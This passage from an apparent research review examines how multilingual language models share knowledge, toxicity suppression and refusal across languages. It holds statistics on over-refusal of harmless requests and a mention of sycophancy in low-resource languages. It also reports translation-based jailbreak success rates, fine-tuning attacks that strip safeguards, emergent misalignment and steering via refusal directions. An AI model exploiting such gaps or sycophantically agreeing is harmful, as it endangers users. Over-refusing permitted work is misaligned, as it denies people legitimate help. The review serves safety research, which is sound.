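When given the text, the model could read German and answer in Hindi almost every time. Output failures therefore can't explain most of the errors in this model, and Goldman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is retrieval. The result is weaker evidence about input failures, because a model given a single passage on one topic can find the answer without recognising the name in the question. Providing the title, which gives the name in its original spelling, did raise the score, but naming the language helped about as much without revealing anything about the name. There must have been some facts that the model could have retrieved but didn't.

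A fact may be out of reach in a language, or the model may favour it there less strongly. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, set out to distinguish these cases. If $z$ holds the relative scores of the possible answers, their model of a less certain response is

$$p_{\text{source}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_s z), \qquad p_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_t z), \qquad \alpha_t < \alpha_s.$$

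The order of the answers is the same in both languages, but the probabilities are more even in the target language. Suppose Ottawa, Toronto and Montreal score 4, 2 and 0 in English, which gives Ottawa a probability of 87 per cent. If the scores are half as large in Chinese, Ottawa's probability is 67 per cent, so a third of the Chinese answers are wrong. Taking the most frequent of ten answers would give Ottawa about nine times in ten. If Toronto had the highest score in Chinese, taking the most frequent answer would make the model wrong more often.

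Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They turned the answers into vectors with a separate text model and compared the averages. On about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic questions, the average for the target languages was as close to the source-language average as differently worded correct answers are to each other. For example, Hindi Wikipedia gives 1992 as the year Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently answers 1992 in Hindi, while its answers in other languages vary widely around that year. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 percentage points.

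The 90 per cent figure may be too high. The target average pools 11 languages, so a consistent error in one of them might not show, although the researchers report the same trend for languages with much and with little training text. A model might also average close to the right year without knowing it, by guessing "late twentieth century" from the name alone.

Results for reasoning models support the idea that models can retrieve many of the facts they miss. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out a chain of thought before answering, its accuracy on ECLeKTic rose by about 8 points in the source language and by 15 points in the others. It reasoned almost entirely in English in both cases. Bajpai and colleagues saw no sign that it first translated the whole question, but it wrote about 15 per cent more when the question was not in the source language.

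### From "Ottawa" to 多伦多

In the example, Llama-2 seems to retrieve the right city but then fail to output it. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, using a new set of 2,619 facts. They scored whole answers because a wrong answer can begin with the correct token. For instance, BLOOM placed an Antarctic mountain in South America (南美洲), whose Chinese name begins with the same character as Antarctica's (南极洲).

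Researchers took questions that a model got right in English and wrong in another language, and used the logit lens to track how three words ranked at each layer: the correct answer in the language of the question, its English equivalent, and the wrong answer the model gave. In the middle layers, the correct answer rose in both languages, as it did on questions the model got right. The wrong answer overtook it only in the final layers, where the model switches to the language of the answer, starting around layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2. In several examples, including a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands, the correct English word was the top token before the switch.

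The curves do not show the English equivalent of the wrong answer. If "Toronto" ranked just below "Ottawa" in the middle layers, retrieval was already unreliable, and a small disturbance during the change to Chinese could reverse their order. The error would then be partly a retrieval failure, as in Piratla and colleagues' account.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair these errors by replacing the last layers with a linear function for each language,

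$$h_N \approx W h_n + b,$$

where $h_n$ is the hidden state at layer 30 in Llama-2 or layer 21 in BLOOM, and $h_N$ is the final one. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in Llama-2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM. That is a real improvement, and it supports the claim that the last layers cause some of the errors. But it removes only about 15 per cent of the wrong answers in each model. The others may begin earlier, or a linear function may be too simple to correct them.

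### The right answer in the wrong language

Tamo and colleagues measured how often Qwen-3-32B answers in the language of the question. When the whole prompt was in one language, it did so on 45 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 66 per cent of maths problems. With English instructions and a question in another language, the multiple-choice figure fell to 8 per cent, while accuracy rose from 52 to 61 per cent. The results for prompts in one language are better evidence of a failure, because answering English instructions in English is not clearly a mistake.

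English words dominated the logit lens until about layer 55 of 64. After that, the language of the question became more probable, and the states of translated prompts, which had been very similar since layer 6, began to move apart. The researchers therefore retrained only the last two layers, about 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters. They used 2,500 business questions in five languages, with step-by-step reasoning in the language of the question, and kept a fifth of them for validation. Each cell gives the share of answers in the right language, then the task score:

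| Test | Before | Last two layers | All layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, prompt in one language | 65.6% / 66.6% | 99.2% / 86.8% | 99.5% / 90.5% | 65.9% / 0.1% |
| Multiple choice, English instructions | 8.4% / 60.5% | 99.6% / 74.4% | 99.9% / 78.8% | 98.3% / 1.7% |
| Reading, with false English answers added | 42.0% / 15.8% | 97.6% / 18.1% | 76.0% / 17.8% | 37.8% / 0.0% |

Retraining two late layers corrected the language of the answers almost as well as retraining all the layers, and did so better when the prompt contained false English answers. The maths score also rose by 20 points, although the training questions were about business. The two layers are unlikely to have learned maths from those questions, but the examples may have taught the model to write out its steps. In BLOOM-7.1B, retraining the last layer put every maths answer in the right language, but under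 4 per cent were correct. This shows that choosing a language and solving the problem are separate abilities.

Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers stayed as similar across languages as before. Changing the last two layers can't affect the layers below them when the prompt is the same, so this result is not a finding about the model.

### Which failures would count against a shared space?

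Output failures are compatible with shared concepts, because late layers would still be specific to each language. A correct answer in the wrong language is evidence against separate processing, since a process that handled only French should produce French. The model could still be using English as a pivot, because finding "Ottawa" in English and mistranslating it would lead to the same behavior. Input failures are also compatible with shared concepts, but they limit the value of sharing, because a language benefits only if its words reach the shared representation.

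Answers can also differ between languages when no step has failed. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The questions were about events after the models' training, so the answers had to come from the articles. When only the non-English article contained the fact, the larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the article's language. Three models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The researchers then inserted a conflicting version of the fact into the English article, and the models strongly tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. Training reduced this preference by up to 61.5 per cent. Conflicting claims in a model's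 training text might have a similar effect, but the study did not test that.

Retrieval failures matter most for the shared-space account. If a model processed each language entirely separately, a fact it learned only from German text would be unavailable in Hindi. Yet even Olmo 2 7B, the weakest model that Goldman and colleagues tested, had a transfer score of 17 per cent. If the facts were confined to one language in training, some knowledge must be shared. A less certain answer in Hindi is also consistent with a shared fact that is more weakly connected to Hindi questions.

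The evidence against sharing would be a fact that the model cannot recall, even with repeated sampling or a hint, after it has mapped the question into the concept space. Piratla and colleagues estimate that at most about 10 per cent of ECLeKTic questions could involve such facts, and they suspect that some of those questions are faulty. Activation patching in an open model could test the ones that aren't. An experimenter would copy the model's internal state for a name from a German run, where the model answers correctly, into a Hindi run, where it doesn't. If the Hindi answer became correct, the model had failed to recognise the name. If later layers clearly used the copied state but the model still could not recall the fact, the fact itself would probably be tied to German.

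## Toxicity training in English and its effect in other languages

A developer who wants a model to stop writing insults in Hindi could train it on Hindi examples, but most safety data is in English. English examples should work too if the model uses the same internal units to produce insults in both languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* and looked for the units responsible. They had little reason to expect success, since in earlier work, training models to refuse harmful requests had carried over poorly to other languages.

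### Training on pairs of English continuations

They used direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. The method compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy of its original self, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

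where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ was 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred text and cuts that of the rejected text to a tenth, the bracket is about 3.0 and the loss falls to 0.55. Nothing in the formula refers to toxicity or to a language, so what the model learns depends entirely on the pairs. Here they were 24,576 English prompts from Wikipedia text, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

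The researchers trained six models, including mGPT, a small multilingual one. They updated every parameter in the two smallest models and trained only adapters in the other four. Adapters are small matrices added to a model, with less than 2 per cent as many parameters as the model itself.

To provoke toxic text they used RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts, in 17 languages. The models wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the average of the highest score per prompt, then the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5:

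| Model | Parameters trained | Highest score, before and after | Prompts with toxic output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | all | 0.502 → 0.157 | 46.8% → 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 0.493 → 0.185 | 45.6% → 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | adapters | 0.517 → 0.269 | 49.2% → 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | adapters | 0.557 → 0.314 | 55.5% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | adapters | 0.613 → 0.298 | 64.2% → 20.1% |
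| Aya-23 8B | adapters | 0.559 → 0.303 | 56.8% → 23.2% |

These measures are based only on the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. If every prompt carried the same risk, 46.8 per cent would mean that about one mGPT continuation in 40 was toxic, and 3.9 per cent that about one in 630 was. The weaker results for the larger models probably come from the adapters, because BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when the researchers trained it with adapters. All six models became less fluent by an automatic measure.

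In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. A drop in Korean after training on English alone is hard to explain if the model processes each language entirely separately. Either concepts shared across languages or a complete pivot through English can explain it.

### Thirty-six neurons

Li and colleagues looked for the mechanism in mGPT's MLPs. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

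$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \phi(k_j \cdot h),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. The key vector $k_j$ determines which hidden states activate neuron $j$, and the value vector $v_j$ is what the neuron then adds to the state.

First, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic English comments. The probe was 94.3 per cent accurate, but labelling every comment non-toxic would have been 90.4 per cent accurate. Of mGPT's 196,608 value vectors, they took the 100 closest to the probe's direction and kept the 36 whose neurons were active on average while the model continued English RTP-LX prompts.

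The researchers applied the logit lens to the 36 value vectors to see which tokens each one promotes. One promoted "porn" and "sex" along with Malay, Arabic and Russian words of similar meaning. Others promoted words for corruption or insults in several languages. But the researchers could not assign a theme to 16 of the vectors, and one they labelled as sexual content mostly promoted ordinary words for women and girls. Suppressing that vector's neuron might make a model write less about women as well as less obscenely.

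These neurons were selected using only English, but before DPO they were active on toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages. After DPO, they were less active in all 17.

The researchers then changed the activations directly. Adding 5 to the activations of four neurons for sexual content turned harmless continuations of "I want to" into obscene ones in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons cut the average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. A search in English would have missed neurons that matter only in Korean, but by this measure such neurons can't have contributed much. However, the paper describes no comparison with 36 random neurons, and a large enough change in activations can damage text in ways that also lower its toxicity score.

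### Does the training work through these neurons?

These edits are good evidence that the neurons can control toxicity in many languages. Li and colleagues also attribute the effect of DPO to suppression of these neurons. That would require DPO to suppress them enough to produce the effect, which the edits don't establish because their offsets were not limited to the changes that training had made.

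Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran the stricter test on four other models. They set the toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average activations after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity lowered it only to 0.488, which is 3 per cent of DPO's reduction. Across the four models, this share ranged from 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B to 24 per cent in GPT-2.

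Most of the effect came from tiny shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the output away from the toxic direction and the rest moved it towards it, so the net shift was away from it. When the researchers patched the first group together, they reproduced about 85 per cent of DPO's effect in Llama and exceeded the full effect in Mistral-7B.

Yang and colleagues used only English prompts and did not test mGPT, so they haven't refuted the account for that model. But 36 shared neurons may not explain the transfer, because the many small shifts act on hidden states that languages partly share and could also affect other languages. Patching post-DPO activations into runs on Hindi or Korean prompts would show how much each group of neurons contributes to the effect in those languages.

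### The same pairs in newer models

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same English pairs on four instruction-tuned models. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred continuations without showing it the rejected ones. These are average scores for the most toxic continuation per prompt, outside English:

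| Model | Before | After DPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The Aya 23 result closely matches the one from Li and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred text made every model more toxic, so harmless English examples alone are not enough. The contrast with a rejected continuation seems to matter. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), however, found that supervised training on matched toxic and neutral texts did transfer, with stronger effects among Indo-European languages.

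DPO also made Llama 3.1 more likely to continue a prompt in the wrong language. In one example, its output stopped being toxic because it switched from German to another language. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the prompt's language, so such cases did not count as successes. After DPO, the Aya models stayed in the right language as often as before but wrote less fluently.

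English may not always be the best language to train from. Qwen2.5's dominant languages are Chinese and English. In *MPO* (2025), a study of broader safety training, the model became safer across languages when the researchers used Chinese as the reference language.

Two studies base training methods on the shared-unit account. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) trains neurons that affect safety in several languages and uses randomly chosen neurons as a control. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) targets whole pathways and reports fewer successful attacks than with either that method or ordinary preference training, with the largest gains outside the high-resource languages. This supports the idea that shared components are a useful place to intervene, but it doesn't show that ordinary English training uses them.

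### Can similarity to English predict the effect?

If English training works through shared states, it should reduce toxicity most in languages whose states most resemble English ones. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance with 200 toxic prompts in each language. For each translated prompt, they checked whether the closest English state belonged to the same prompt, then averaged the accuracy over all layers. Across languages, the correlation between this average and the percentage drop in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. In mGPT, resemblance to English therefore accounts for about 53 per cent of the variation in the drop between languages.

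The languages at the top mostly share an alphabet, many words and a language family with English. The four at the bottom also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so we can't tell from a correlation which of these factors explains the ranking.

In newer models the pattern mostly disappeared. The next table gives rank correlations with the change in toxicity, so a negative number means that languages with a higher value improved more:

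| Model | Similarity to English | Share of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | −0.44 |

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text is the better predictor. That is true of most of these models, but the evidence is weak. With 16 languages, a rank correlation normally has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The web share is also only a proxy for the training data, which the developers haven't disclosed.

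The two studies also measured similarity differently. Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the cosine between each sentence and its English version. If every Korean state had a cosine of 0.9 with every English state, that average would be high, but picking the right translation out of 200 would be guesswork. So the older result might have held up better with the older measure.

An intervention would be stronger evidence than either correlation. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, used one to study language understanding, correcting wrong answers in other languages by copying in middle-layer states from the English version of the same question. An equivalent test for toxicity would copy English states into a DPO-trained model as it processes a Hindi prompt, then check whether the output became less toxic. A drop in toxicity would still be ambiguous, because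 the copied states would also carry the model's better grasp of English.

### Harmful training also spreads

Shared units should spread the effects of harmful training across languages, as well as those of beneficial training. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs in one language at a time. Unsafe answers became much more common in all the languages tested, though the models could still answer ordinary questions in those languages. The fine-tuning used far fewer examples than the toxicity training, but removing a safeguard may be easier than creating one.

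A broader effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also misbehaves on unrelated topics. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned the 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya models on harmful English text and tested them in eight languages, including Portuguese and Yoruba. The misbehaviour appeared in other languages, but unevenly.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests one reason why the effect might be uneven across languages. The closer a test prompt's representation was to the centre of the training data, the more the model misbehaved, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. The study compared prompts, not languages. If the relationship also holds between languages, those whose representations lie closest to the English training data would be most affected, and good alignment with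 English would be a weakness as well as a benefit.

Such comparisons need care. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Apparent quick recoveries from it largely vanished once they controlled for response length. Translations differ in length and in how they split into tokens, which could explain some of the unevenness between languages.

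### What the scores can miss

Both toxicity studies depend on Perspective API. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it judges text without context, systematically misses implicit hate speech and has given high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Its developer, Jigsaw, also retrained it without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of English prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. Such changes can distort comparisons between papers, but they don't affect a comparison of scores before and after training if the same version produced both. Researchers will not be able to score new continuations with the service after it closes on December 31, 2026.

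A model can also get a low toxicity score without its output becoming less hostile. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the models trained with DPO often treated a toxic prompt as a quotation and continued it like a news report. This may be a change of style, which could transfer between languages without involving any neuron for toxicity. In another case, Llama 3.1's continuation of an antisemitic English prompt contained no slurs but accused Jews of having "stolen our heritage".

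Many of the RTP-LX prompts are translations from English. Others come from native material meant to provoke culture-specific toxicity, but Li and colleagues did not analyse these separately. An insult that works only in Korean could have survived the training without changing the average much. Perspective's 17 languages also leave out those with the least training text, where other safety measures work least well. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), 95 per cent of harmful prompts in Swahili still succeeded against Qwen-3-8B after DPO, compared with 9 per cent in Italian. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, by Beniwal, Singh and Silpasuwanchai, likewise found that models agreed with users' false opinions much more often in low-resource languages.

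An easy test can make representations look more widely shared across languages than they are. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests in English and applied it to nine other languages. The probe seemed to transfer when the harmless examples were ordinary instructions. When they were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, its AUROC, the chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one, fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. The probe used to select mGPT's 36 neurons was also trained on an easy contrast, between toxic and ordinary comments, so it may have found neurons for offensive vocabulary, which is easier to share across languages than a judgement about harm.

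## Refusal of harmful requests across languages

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and much of that training is in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. These findings do not rule out shared concepts, because a model can represent harm similarly in every language and still refuse less reliably in some of them.

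### Refusal as a direction

To find out how a model represents refusal, researchers run it on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They take the hidden state at the end of each request, average the states in each set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The vector $r$ is the refusal direction. The further a state lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

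Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's hidden states have only two coordinates, one for harm and one for language. The model refuses when the harm coordinate is above 5. Within each group, requests vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Refusal direction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
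| English | (2, 3) | (8, 3) | (6, 0) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Language A | (3, −3) | (5.5, −3) | (2.5, 0) | 69% | 2% |

The two refusal directions differ only in length, so their cosine similarity is 1. But harmful requests lie on average three standard deviations above the cutoff in English and only half a standard deviation above it in Language A. The model therefore answers the 31 per cent of harmful requests in Language A that fall below the cutoff.

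Lowering the cutoff to 4.25, halfway between the two averages for Language A, would make the model refuse 89 per cent of the harmful requests in that language but also 11 per cent of the harmless ones. To improve both figures, training would have to move the two groups further apart.

### Parallel directions in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for this geometry in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used Google Translate to put English requests into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they calculated a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

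The refusal directions of different languages were approximately parallel. The cosine similarity between one language's refusal direction and the corresponding differences in other languages was consistently high around the layer where the researchers had taken the direction. It peaked at about layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma, all roughly in the middle of the model. The results are heat maps over layers and positions, so there is no single number for how parallel the directions are.

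Later layers also use this direction. Adding the English direction to Gemma's hidden states cut the share of harmful requests it answered to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, the share fell by roughly half, to 28 per cent. Directions from German and Thai had similar effects. These results are good evidence against separate refusal mechanisms for each language, but like the results of patching between translation prompts, they are consistent with either an English pivot or shared concepts.

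Wang and colleagues' choice of requests limits what we can conclude from the parallel directions. They discarded harmful requests if the model's first token was unlikely to begin a refusal, so the directions describe requests that the model tended to refuse in each language, not the ones it answered. In their plots, the harmful requests that the model answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones, which is consistent with the invented example.

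The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart from requests for dangerous help. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* uses a harder test, in which the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The refusal directions might look less alike under that test.

### How well harmful and harmless requests separate

To measure the separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. If a request's average distance is $a$ to others in its own group and $b$ to those in the other group, its score is

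$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

For example, distances of 3 and 5 give a score of 0.4. The average over all requests is near 1 for two tight groups that lie far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. The following table compares it with the share of 572 harmful requests that two of the models answered:

| | Llama: separation | Llama: answered | Gemma: separation | Gemma: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
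| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% | 0.29 | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English had the best separation in all three models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why refusal fails in other languages. Gemma's results roughly fit this explanation. But in Llama, the order of the other languages is nearly reversed, with the model answering more harmful requests in languages with better separation. Qwen also separated Yoruba better than German but refused far less often in Yoruba.

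The researchers attribute the moderate Yoruba scores to harmful requests that lie close to one another but not far from the harmless ones. Another possible reason is that the silhouette score ignores where the groups lie relative to the point at which the model refuses. Suppose that in Language B, the harmless requests average 0 on the harm coordinate and the harmful ones average 4. The gap is wider than in Language A, but the model refuses only 16 per cent of the harmful requests because most fall below the cutoff of 5. Good refusal therefore requires both separation between the groups and the right position relative to the cutoff.

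The underlying problem may also arise earlier in the model. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They took their measurements at the layer where refusal is strongest, so they can't tell whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and did not refuse.

### Refusal rates in 2026

These models date from 2024, and newer ones vary widely. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on variants of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases in each request with labelled slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots again in the new language. Harmless fillings gave matched requests that a model should answer. Each figure below is a percentage, and lower is better:

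| Model | Original English, answered | Translated, answered | With local references, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

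Olmo refused every original English request but answered about one in seven of the translated ones. Llama did worse in English than in translation. Qwen refused harmful requests reliably across many languages and refused few harmless ones, although it refused 17 per cent of the harmless requests in a second test set. That set had 500 requests in 44 languages, and requests succeeded against Olmo, Gemma and the two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often in translation as in the original English. Gemma's gap between English and translated requests ran the other way on the first set, so the gap depends on the requests as well as the languages.

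Translation may cause only part of Olmo's increase. HarmBench has been public since 2024, and a model could have learned to refuse its exact wording. The translated versions also have new fillings, so they differ from the originals in more than language. Comparing them with English versions from the same templates would isolate the effect of language better.

The over-refusal figures are probably too high. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check the labels. The experts agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels but only 65 per cent of the harmless ones, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes by GPT-OSS-20B may have been reasonable.

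A model can also appear safe because it didn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked whether models could recover the goal of a harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2 per cent of the goals in English but only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent in four lower-resource languages. The average rate of harmful output fell from 64.3 per cent in English to 52.7 per cent in those languages, but the fall came from requests the models had not understood. When they understood the request, the rate was 71.0 per cent, slightly higher than the 67.9 per cent for the same requests in English.

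In the same study, refusals made up 70.1 per cent of the answers that were not harmful in English, compared with 23.3 to 60.8 per cent in six other languages. Many of the rest were unusable. As models improve in these languages, unusable answers should become rarer, and harmful answers could become more common if refusal doesn't improve too. Wang and colleagues' measure may instead overstate compliance, because their classifier had only two labels, refusal and compliance, and could have counted a confused answer in Yoruba as compliance.

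*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection was weakest against attempts to trick the model into answering and strongest against violations of intellectual property. Where people and the automated judge disagreed, the report relied on the human judgements.

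Wrongful refusals do not consistently favour English. *PowerBench* (2026) tested requests for help in gaining or shifting power by harmless and legal means, and found that the favoured languages differed between models. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 1.5 per cent of medical questions in Swahili and 2.0 per cent in Zulu, compared with 0.44 per cent across nine languages. Its refusals were rare, but 14 of the 16 were in these two languages. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06 per cent, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

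### What system cards report

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards, but pooled results can hide differences between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 pools results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 per cent of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. The average would be similar if the rate were 99 per cent in six languages and 70 per cent in the seventh, since $(6 \times 99 + 70)/7 \approx 94.9$.

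*Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. This is reassuring about widely spoken languages but is not evidence about Yoruba or Somali. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the change in multilingual safety from Gemini 3 Pro, 0.11 percentage points, but not the actual rate or the weakest language.

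### Training on more languages

The most direct remedy is safety training in more languages. Neuwinger and colleagues built a training set in 44 languages, with harmful requests, matched harmless ones and suitable answers. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the preference method from the toxicity studies. These are the results before and after training for four instruction-tuned models. The first two columns of figures use the multilingual HarmBench variants, and the last is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems:

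| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Every model got better at refusing harmful requests, and the improvement was almost as large in languages absent from the training set as in those it included. This supports the idea that models use shared internal mechanisms to refuse requests in different languages. It doesn't show how many training languages the models needed.

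Safety training led Olmo to refuse about a fifth of the harmless requests, while both Apertus models refused fewer than before. All four models became less accurate in maths. The researchers think this may come from the general instruction data they mixed in, so safety training may be possible without this loss.

The gains were also less consistent on tests from other sources. The training and test requests in the table came from the same template method, although from different English originals. On PolyTox, a toxicity test, Apertus-8B worsened slightly from 4.7 to 5.8 per cent, and Llama from 4.4 to 6.1 per cent. On OR-Bench, a test of wrongful refusal, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6 to 24.8 per cent, though the researchers judged that about a fifth of those prompts should be refused.

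*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to refuse in 12 languages, starting from versions of Llama 3.1 that lacked normal refusal behaviour. This makes it easier to attribute later refusals to the new training. Neuwinger and colleagues found that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly to other languages.

### Changing representations or adding a classifier

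Wang and colleagues' geometric findings suggest a more targeted remedy, which they did not test: training the model to separate harmful and harmless requests better in its hidden states. Adding the refusal direction to every state is simpler but shifts both groups. In the invented example, adding 2 to the harm coordinate in Language A would raise the refusal rate from 69 to 99 per cent for harmful requests and from 2 to 50 per cent for harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' near-zero rates after adding the direction cover only harmful requests, so they don't show the effect on harmless ones.

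Another option is to train shared components, as *Who Bridges Safety?* did. Such methods could protect more languages without needing data in each one, but only when the model already maps a request to the shared representation of harm.

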